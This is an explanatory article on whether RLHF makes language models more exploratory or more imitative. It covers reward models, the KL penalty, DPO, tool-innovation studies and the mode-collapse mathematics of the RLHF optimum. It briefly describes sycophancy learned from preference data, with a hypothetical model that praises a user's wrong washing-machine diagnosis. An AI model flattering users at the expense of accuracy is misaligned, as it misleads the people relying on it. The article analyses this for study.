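# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models more exploratory or more imitative?

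## What does training on human feedback do, and what counts as exploration?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to produce the preferred kind. The field's primary reference, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of a program playing Atari games. The method became famous through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

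Researchers disagree about how RLHF affects a model's ability to find things out. Some argue that it teaches a model to respond to human judgement without making it better at forming and testing its own hypotheses. Others argue that people can recognise a good answer they could not have written, so their feedback can take a model beyond anything in the text it learned from. Some of the disagreement is about words, since "exploration" has at least three meanings in this debate and "imitation" has two. A finished chatbot has also usually gone through other kinds of training besides RLHF.

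### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that each token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as reducing the statistical distance between the text the model generates and the text it trained on. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

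Matching human text is also a poor goal in itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people might share. Developers want a model to recognize the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. The model trains on example answers, under the same next-token rule. The best-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. The model still learns to reproduce text during SFT, but the text comes from different writers.

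### From comparisons to a reward model

People can also give feedback by comparing answers instead of writing them. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, a central reason this works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the comparison set covered about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from the fine-tuned model itself. The labels are only relative, and Lambert notes that a labeller still marks one answer as better even if all of them are wrong.

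Labellers also disagree. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which means that on more than a quarter of comparisons two people made different choices. The standard way of handling this is to treat a preference as a probability. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assigns each answer a score $r$ and makes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the scores:

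$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose that 70 of 100 labellers prefer A and 30 prefer B. The odds on A are 7 to 3, and the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of those odds, $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. An even split would give a difference of zero, and a split of 90 to 10 would give about 2.2. Only the difference has meaning, so scores of 1.00 and 0.15 imply the same preference as scores of 11.00 and 10.15.

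A reward model is a language model that computes such scores. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that outputs token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. The training minimises, over all comparisons, the quantity

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

which is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. In the 70 to 30 case the total is smallest when the gap is exactly $\ln(7/3)$. Any wider gap would cost more on the 30 dissenting comparisons than it would save on the 70 others.

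The gap between the two scores measures how often people prefer A, but not whether they prefer it because it is more accurate, longer or more agreeable. The predictions are also not especially accurate. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72% accuracy, and those of labellers in the group left out with 70%. The small drop suggests that the scores generalise to similar people. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

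### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a person to judge each answer. For the last stage of training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

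Left to itself, this process would chase the reward model's score wherever it led, including into text on which the reward model had never trained and where its scores mean little. The objective therefore contains a second term:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Training maximizes the expected reward of the model $\pi$'s answers $y$ to prompts $x$, minus $\beta$ times the model's distance from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the model after SFT. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers the current model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when both models give every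 answer the same probability.

A larger $\beta$ strengthens the KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point and reduces the reward model's influence. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, the penalty on that answer is $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, well below the 0.85 by which A outscored B in the example above. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it is 1.15, which is more than A's advantage.

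Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's output within the range of text where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since a model that maximised reward alone could end up producing only a single high-scoring answer. How much variety remains in practice depends on the optimum of this objective, and therefore on $\beta$.

RLHF is much narrower than reinforcement learning in general. Lambert's introductory example of ordinary reinforcement learning is a thermostat that starts by switching a heater on and off at random and learns, over many episodes, to heat the room when it is cold. RLHF starts with a model that already has extensive habits, and the answers it tries are ones to which that model gives some appreciable probability. Its episodes are also very short. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, after the slot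 machine, because each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. The answer has no effect on which prompt comes next, whereas each of the thermostat's actions changes the temperature it must respond to next.

### DPO, verifiable rewards and judges who are not human

RLHF in this strict sense is one of several methods that people loosely call RLHF. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, which has the same objective but uses no separate reward model. DPO trains on a fixed collection of answer pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. The adjustments are largest where the model's current ranking is most wrong. The model writes no new answers during training, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore likens DPO to supervised learning. The term preference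 training covers RLHF, DPO and any other training on judgements of which of two answers is better.

Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) still uses reinforcement learning but changes the source of the reward. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name and replaced the reward model with an automatic check. The model earns a reward only if its output passes the check, for example by correctly answering a mathematics problem or obeying a precise instruction. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, although people still have to choose the problems and write the checks.

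Developers often run these methods one after another, which makes it hard to say which of them produced a given trait. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open Tülu 3 models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and released the model from each stage. In the largest version, the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 30.4% after SFT to 49.8% after DPO, but only to 51.4% after RLVR. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR. Comparing only the base model with the finished one would combine the effects of all three stages, including the opposite effects of DPO and RLVR on MATH. Comparisons between neighbouring stages are therefore much better evidence about preference training.

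The feedback in RLHF does not always come from humans. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that people were the only source of reliable feedback when developers trained the first models with this method. Once GPT-4-class systems arrived, data from language models became good enough to compete with human data, and it was cheaper and faster to obtain. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, describes such data as increasingly replacing human annotation. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) lists both people and language models as sources of preference labels in its account of the standard pipeline. According to Lambert, the exact mixture behind the latest commercial models is unknown. Some preference data require no judge. In mathematics, for example, developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and mark the correct one as preferred.

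A result about preference training is thus not always a result about human feedback. If a model's outputs become less varied after DPO on pairs that another model judged, the cause could be the objective, the judge's preferences, or the pairs themselves.

### Three senses of exploration

In reinforcement learning, exploration traditionally means trying actions whose reward is still uncertain. For language models, *training-time exploration* means trying unusual answers during training to learn how they are rewarded. RLHF includes some of this because the model samples its answers at random from its own probabilities. It sometimes produces an improbable answer, and if the reward model scores that answer highly, training makes it more likely. An answer the model never samples gets no reward, however good it is. The amount of exploration depends on how widely the starting model spreads its probability,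 how many answers it samples, and how strongly the KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point. DPO on a fixed set of pairs involves no exploration during tuning, because the only unusual answers it can learn from are those already in the set.

Researchers disagree about how far such a search can reach. Lambert has described post-training (everything that follows pretraining) as "elicitation", meaning that it draws out abilities the base model already has. He now expects that description to hold only for lighter training recipes, as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning.

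*Output diversity* is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. It is a property of the model at a given moment, whatever process produced it, and researchers measure it by sampling several answers and comparing them. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) measured it with Self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a model's answers share, so a high value means low diversity. They plotted Self-BLEU against task performance instead of combining the two into one score. This showed that, in their experiments with school mathematics problems, larger models performed better and also gave answers more similar to one another.

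Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, makes a model's answers more diverse without the model having learned anything. Diversity still affects exploration during training, because judges and reward models have little to choose between when a model's samples are nearly identical.

*Active inquiry* means asking questions, running tests or choosing actions to obtain missing information. To detect it, researchers have to follow a model over several steps and see whether it obtains that information and changes its answer accordingly. Sampling one reply to a prompt, or even a hundred, is not enough. Early RLHF was poorly suited to active inquiry because each episode ended after one answer. If the model replied with a question, the reward model scored that question before anyone had answered it. Developers can collect preferences at every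 turn of a longer conversation, but Lambert reports that they usually collect them only for the final turn.

### Two senses of imitation

The simplest form of imitation is reproducing human text, which pretraining and SFT both do. Wulfmeier and colleagues observe that preference training also involves this imitation, because it starts from a model trained on human text and includes a term that pulls the model back towards that starting point. Ouyang and colleagues added a more direct form of imitation to InstructGPT, an influential RLHF model. To recover performance lost on standard language tests, they included updates in the reinforcement learning stage that raised the probability of the original pretraining text.

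The other form is conforming to human judgement, which means producing what judges approve of, whether or not anyone has ever written it. Chaudhari and colleagues use article summaries to illustrate the contrast. SFT trains a model to copy examples of good summaries, whereas in RLHF the aim is to infer what makes people call a summary good and then optimise for that. Since a reward model can score any text, the highest score may go to a summary that no demonstrator would have produced, which is the main reason to think RLHF can go beyond imitation.

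The scores can be no better than the human judgements behind them. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. If these people prefer flattering answers, a model that matches their preferences will give them. Lambert lists sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, among the biases that models pick up from preference data.

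The two forms can conflict. Most code on the web is ordinary, so a model that reproduces it faithfully will write ordinary code. Rafailov and colleagues want a coding assistant to favor the rare, excellent examples in its training data. Such a model would satisfy human judges more, even though its output would be less like typical human text.

### A faulty washing machine

Suppose a user says that their washing machine stops before the spin cycle and that the motor has probably burned out. The cause could also be a blocked drain, a faulty door lock or an unbalanced load, and the user's description alone is not enough to tell which.

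One model, sampled twenty times, names eight different causes and states each as fact. Its output is diverse, but none of its replies seeks the information needed to distinguish a blocked drain from a broken lock. Another model gives almost the same reply all twenty times, asking whether water is left in the drum and whether the washing machine will spin when empty. It then bases its diagnosis on the user's answers. Its first replies score low on any measure of diversity, but it investigates the fault much better than the first model does.

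The second model's habit is weak evidence of how it arose. During reinforcement learning, the model may have tried hundreds of different openings until one with the right questions scored well. In that case, a lot of exploration in training produced a single fixed routine. Or the developers may have fine-tuned the model on transcripts of repair technicians, who ask exactly these questions. The model would then be asking them in imitation of the technicians, without having tried anything unusual in training.

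Another model generates a reply that agrees the motor has burned out, praises the user's diagnosis and recommends a replacement. If the people whose ratings trained its reward model preferred replies that agreed with them, this reply conforms closely to human judgement, though it may be unlike anything a technician has ever written.

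## Why might human judgements teach imitation rather than discovery?

The best-known case for treating language models as imitators comes from developmental psychology. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, describe the models as cultural technologies, meaning tools that, like writing or libraries, help people pass on what others already know. Their argument is about language models in general and mentions RLHF only briefly. It runs roughly as follows:

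1. Passing on what people know is a different activity from finding out what is true. A library does its job well if it preserves a book accurately, including the book's mistakes.
2. Innovation depends on finding out what is true, and this takes contact with the world. A learner has to act, see what happens, and change its mind when the result is unexpected.
3. Language models learn from the statistics of text and images that people have made, which suits them to passing knowledge on.
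4. They should therefore be good at reproducing human knowledge and comparatively poor at discovering new tools or causes.

The claim about contact with the world is the easiest to dispute. Human text contains the results of many experiments, including failed ones, and a model might learn from these records how tools and causes work in general. Yiu and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and conclude only that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to innovate as a small child does.

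They say even less about RLHF. They write that it "may itself be considered a method for enabling cultural transmission". A labeller who prefers one answer to another does pass on a standard of what a good answer looks like. But they also call the effects of RLHF opaque, and they cannot tell whether it explains GPT-4's better score in their tests. Their paper is therefore not evidence that RLHF makes a model more imitative.

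*[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) quotes a 2025 essay in which David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert looks at an action and decides whether it is good. They argue that such rewards usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They want grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment.

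Suppose a user asks how to revive a stale loaf of bread. One answer recommends an effective method, running the loaf briefly under the tap and then heating it in the oven. Another recommends wrapping it in a dry cloth overnight, which doesn't work. Labellers who have tried neither may well prefer the cloth, because wetting bread sounds like a mistake. If 70 out of 100 prefer it, the reward model learns to score the cloth about 0.85 higher, and reinforcement learning then makes the useful answer rarer, without anyone having tested either method.

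### Choosing an unusual tool

Yiu and colleagues tested their argument by giving children, adults and language models two tasks. In the innovation task, participants chose an object to replace a missing tool. For example, they had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help here, whereas the teapot is unrelated to compasses but has a round bottom that is easy to trace around. In the imitation task, participants chose the object that went best with the usual tool.

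People and GPT-4 did about equally well on the imitation task, with 84.9% and 83.3%. The innovation scores were much further apart:

| Participants | Innovation score |
|---|---|
| Adults (30) | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 (42) | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 58.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | 8.87% |

Text-davinci-003 scored 8.87%, well below the roughly 33% expected from choosing at random among three objects, so its errors were systematic. Presumably it kept choosing the object that appears most often alongside the missing tool in human text, as a pure imitator would.

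The rise in scores from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because even text-davinci-003, the lowest scorer, had gone through RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, whereas its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had only supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated samples. OpenAI also used RLHF on gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The three models differ in other ways that OpenAI has never fully described, and none of these scores compares the same model before and after RLHF. At most, they show that RLHF does not guarantee success on this task and does not rule out a fairly high score.

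*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) also questions how much the gap between children and GPT-4 means. GPT-4 scored 9.3 percentage points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody concluded from that second gap that children struggle to innovate.

Gjerde and colleagues then ran a harder version of the test. They wrote 20 new questions, so that no model could have seen the answers in training, and offered four objects instead of three, two of them associated with the missing tool. Someone who had to drive in a nail without a hammer, for instance, would need to pass over a screwdriver and pick a saucepan. When the prompt told GPT-4o to evaluate each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%, within a point of the average for 100 British adults. When the prompt asked only for the name of an object, it scored 12 to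 14 points below the adults. GPT-3.5 scored far lower in every condition.

The change of prompt thus raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11 points at the same temperature, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and the children in 2023. Some of what looked like a missing ability may have been due to the prompt. Higher temperatures left GPT-4o's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered GPT-3.5's, so more random choices did not help either model find unusual tools that worked.

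More recent models still struggle with a more demanding kind of tool use. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including members of the GPT-5 family, on tasks that require a model to name an object, the part of it to use, and the physical property that makes this use possible. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The models often picked a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. The GPT-5 models are strong at logical reasoning, but they were worse at discovering new tools than Qwen3-32B, an open model. In an interactive version of the test, models tended to settle early on a wrong hypothesis.

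CreativityBench is a different test from the one in 2023, so we can't infer from its results how the newer models would do on the original questions. Its results and those for GPT-4o suggest that models no longer have much trouble picking an odd object from a short list, but still have trouble working out why it would do the job. Neither study separates the effects of preference training from those of the rest of a model's training.

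### Learning from someone else's experiments

The other study by Yiu and colleagues used a blicket detector, which psychologists have used with children since 2000. The machine responds when the right objects, called blickets, are placed on it, and the child has to work out which objects are blickets and what rule the machine follows. The rule is either disjunctive, meaning any single blicket sets it off, or conjunctive, meaning it takes two together. The children could try any combinations they liked, but the researchers gave the language models only the children's experiments and results as text and asked them to draw conclusions.

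Yiu and colleagues count this among the things that children could do and the models could not, but they compared children who had run experiments with models that had read notes on those experiments. The comparison can show how well a model infers a rule from evidence, but not whether it would have chosen informative tests, which is the main part of active inquiry.

Reading someone else's notes may put people at a disadvantage too. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) reports that adults who chose their own tests on a similar machine did well on conjunctive rules, unlike adults in earlier studies, who only watched. The results suggest that exploring helps most when learners see the outcomes of their own choices. A fair comparison would therefore let the models choose too, and researchers have since done this. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 study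 in which model agents reliably inferred disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones, a bias they share with adults but not with young children.

### Recognising an answer nobody could write

The opposing argument is that people can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, point out that checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one. A model that keeps proposing answers and receiving human labels on them could therefore "gradually push beyond the boundary of human capabilities". They present this as a hope, and see the amount of feedback required as a major barrier.

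A reward model can score answers that nobody has written, so the result of training depends on how often judges prefer the better of two answers. If they are right 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their comparisons exactly scores the better answer about 0.41 higher. In the case of the stale loaf, they were right only 30% of the time, and training went in the wrong direction. Judges can therefore improve the model even if they are often wrong and could not write the better answer themselves, as long as they are right more than half the time about that kind of answer.

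Some evidence suggests that ease of checking matters in practice. Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning often works better than fitting the language model directly to the same comparisons, as DPO does. This is puzzling because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) finds evidence for an explanation that applies when answers are easier to verify than to generate. The rule for telling good answers from bad ones is then relatively simple, so it is easier to learn. Once the reward model has learned it, reinforcement learning needs to search only among language models that do well by a simple rule, a much smaller set than all the models it might otherwise consider.

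### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which also covers the Atari experiment, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. A clear example of learning from recognition alone is the backflip they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do. Even a person who can do a backflip cannot show Hopper which forces to apply at its joints, and it is unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards the movement.

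Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, comparing 900 pairs of one- or two-second video clips in less than an hour. A reward model learned from their choices while a robot called Hopper trained on the model's rewards. Hopper eventually did backflips consistently, landing upright each time and starting again. It began with random movements, so it had no human example to copy.

Human judgement even helped with exploration in Enduro, one of the Atari games. The score depends on overtaking other cars, which a program acting at random rarely manages. Labellers tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, so the program could learn from their preferences long before it could earn points. It did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, which is the sort of grounded reward that Silver and Sutton recommend. A different algorithm trained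 on the score had done about as well as the program trained on human judgements.

In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that judges found short clips of the game too confusing to evaluate. In another test, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, so the reward model later had to score behaviour unlike anything the judges had seen. In Pong, the program trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score. People therefore need to keep giving feedback as a system finds new behaviour.

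It is less certain how much of this applies to language models. Hopper began with no learned behaviour, while a language model starts with behaviour learned from human text, and the KL penalty penalises large departures from it. The judges could also see the results of the robot's movements, such as a fall on its head. A labeller reading about stale bread sees only a description of an action and has to guess the result. The backflip is strong evidence that people can reward behaviour they could not produce, provided they can watch it succeed or fail, but it is weaker evidence about advice they can only read.

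Hopper's discovery was also limited. Christiano and colleagues had already decided that they wanted a backflip, and the robot found a way to do one. Silver and Sutton's ceiling still applies, but it is higher because it depends on what people can recognise as good rather than on what they can do. The gap between the two probably varies a great deal by subject. It may be large in mathematics and programming, but very small in medical advice, where a judge would have to wait months to find out whether a treatment worked.

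Judges can also reward a new answer only if the model produces it. If the starting model gives an excellent answer once in 100,000 attempts, there is only about a 1% chance that it will appear in 1,000 samples, and if it doesn't, judges can't favour it. Xie and colleagues make this point about ordinary online training, in which the model samples from its own probabilities. Their algorithm adds a bonus for departing from the usual answers.

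### Feedback in language learning

*LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) compares pretraining to passive exposure to language, and RLHF to the responses children get from the people around them. Adults show a child whether a sentence worked by nodding or by asking "what do you mean?" On this view, a model trained with RLHF does more than passively absorb text. But the feedback, as the paper describes it, brings the learner closer to what the language community expects, which sounds a lot like passing on existing conventions.

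A preliminary experiment by Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. English speakers often choose the wrong verb form when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb, as in "The dog with the cats are". They gave unfinished sentences of several types to davinci, a GPT-3 base model, and to text-davinci-003. On sentences like this one, davinci was correct 97% of the time and text-davinci-003 only 28%. Across nine types of sentence, the base model's scores did not correlate with human scores (−0.04), while text-davinci-003's correlated strongly (0.86).

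Probably no one at OpenAI wanted the model to make these mistakes. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that such errors were already in the pretraining text and that labellers may have unconsciously favoured answers containing them. They conclude that RLHF amplifies what a model could already do and does not create new behaviour.

The comparison between these two models is weak evidence for that conclusion. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues say that the main difference between them is "seemingly" RLHF, but text-davinci-003 also belongs to the later GPT-3.5 generation, and OpenAI's published training method for such models includes supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Either of these could have made its errors more human. Even if RLHF was responsible, the test had only two possible answers, "is" and "are", so a model could not come up with anything new.

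### What each argument predicts

If human feedback mainly passes on existing standards, preference training should make some of the starting model's answers more frequent and add few new ones. The trained model would do better when each model gets one attempt at a problem, but the starting model should catch up over hundreds of attempts, because it can produce the same solutions, only less often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If recognising good answers leads to discovery, the trained model should stay ahead even when $k$ is large, because it solves problems that the starting model practically never solves.

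The arguments also lead to different predictions about good answers that look wrong. On the transmission view, preference training should generally make such answers rarer, and replacing human approval with an automatic check should produce clearly different results. The recognition argument is compatible with this where judges have to guess, as with stale bread. But where judges can check the answer, as with proofs and programs, it implies the opposite, and an automatic reward should have much less of an advantage.

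Whether human feedback teaches a model to inquire actively depends a lot on what the labellers see. If the transmission argument is right, a model will learn to ask questions or run tests only to the extent that labellers already like to see this in a reply. If the recognition argument is right, a model could learn to ask better questions than its labellers would have thought of, as long as they see how the conversation or experiment turns out. If they see only the first reply, they must compare a question with a complete and confident answer, and neither argument gives much reason to expect them to prefer the question.

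A loss of output diversity would not by itself show whether human judgements teach imitation or discovery. Shared standards could make a model's answers more alike, but so could a discovery. Hopper, for example, ended up repeating a single routine that no one had shown it. Lost variety would support the transmission argument only if some of the lost answers were good.

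## Why can optimising for approval narrow a model's answers?

Suppose that 70 of 100 labellers prefer one answer to another, and that the starting model gives the two answers equally often. With the KL penalty at a strength developers commonly use, the ideal model under the RLHF objective gives the more popular answer over 99.9% of the time, rather than about 70%. This happens even if the labellers have no bias and the reward model matches their split exactly. If the labellers have biases, such as a liking for familiar wording or for agreement, the objective magnifies those in the same way.

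### The optimum of the objective

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is a sum over all possible answers $y$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r(y)$ equals $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The sum then becomes

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the model and the expression under the fraction line, except that this expression doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives a proper probability distribution:

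$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is now $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z$ depends only on the reference model, the rewards and $\beta$, so training can raise the objective only by reducing the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best possible model therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. DPO has the same optimum.

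Comparing two answers removes $Z$ from the calculation:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The difference between two Bradley-Terry scores is the logarithm of the odds that judges prefer one answer to the other, so the last factor is those odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If two answers are equally likely before training and judges split 70 to 30 between them, the odds after training are $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. These are 7 to 3 when $\beta$ is 1, matching the judges' split, but $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, when $\beta$ is 0.1.

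The same calculation applies to the stale loaf. Seventy of the 100 labellers wrongly preferred wrapping it in a cloth, so at this setting the trained model would recommend the tap and the oven about once in 4,800 answers.

### Rare answers and impossible ones

The formula can make an answer common even if it was rare at the start. Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts and an ordinary one the rest of the time, and 70 of 100 judges prefer the excellent one. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model gives the excellent answer about once in 430 attempts, but with $\beta$ at 0.1, it does so 83% of the time.

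The two answers are equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals $\beta$ times the difference in the logarithms of their starting probabilities, which here happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.12. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty, which lets a rare answer with a higher reward overtake a common one but also leaves little probability for any other answer.

An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any reward factor gives zero. Language models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny one has nearly the same effect. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer with a starting probability of $10^{-50}$ would become as likely as one that was almost certain at the start only if judges preferred it by 100,000 to 1. The model would also have to produce it at least once during training, which the formula for the optimum assumes.

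This partly supports both sides of the debate about imitation. The starting model's probabilities still affect the result, however long training continues. But after training, a model can give an answer most of the time that it almost never gave before.

### Majority preferences

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, would like a model's answers to represent the range of views people hold. They imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Under their formula, the probability that the trained model gives an answer is proportional to the answer's probability before training times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who like it best. If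 the four answers start out equally likely, a model trained with $\beta$ at 0.1 recommends the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. Their proof assumes that the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to several options, and that training solves the objective exactly. Real preferences can violate the first assumption, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

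They attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. A stronger penalty preserves more variety, but its coefficient, $\beta$, also controls how closely the model follows the reference model. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives answers that are probable under the reference model, minus an entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Since $\beta$ multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to make the model depend less on the reference model also weakens the incentive for variety.

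Magnifying the majority's preference is sometimes useful. On HH-RLHF, a large public dataset of human comparisons, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If judges pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, the optimal model at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the better answer about 98% of the time. This works like a majority vote, and it considerably strengthens the argument from recognition, since fallible judges can train a model that makes far fewer mistakes than they do. But it only helps when one answer is better, and on income inequality the minority holds a different view rather than making a mistake.

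### The other form of the penalty

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines whether another form of KL penalty would preserve more variety. Mode collapse means a model settles on one kind of good answer when several exist. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure the distance between the trained model and the reference model. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while the forward KL averages over the reference model's.

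Researchers often describe the reverse form as "mode seeking" and the forward form as "mass covering", and some have switched to the forward form to keep answers diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to cases where a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, has to approximate one with several peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match several peaks at once. What matters is then how many peaks the optimum has, and this depends on the rewards, the reference model and $\beta$. The forward penalty has a different optimum:

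$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the 70 to 30 example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds are about 17 to 1, compared with 4,800 to 1 for the reverse form. The forward penalty therefore narrows the answers much less at the same $\beta$, although $\beta$ doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two objectives. Even so, the forward penalty gives the more popular answer 94% of the probability when $\beta$ is 0.1, and over 99% when $\beta$ is 0.01, where the odds are about 170 to 1.

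GX-Chen and colleagues identify two common situations in which both forms of the penalty lead to a narrow optimum. One is a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards. With the reverse form and a $\beta$ of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another answer with the same probability under the reference model.

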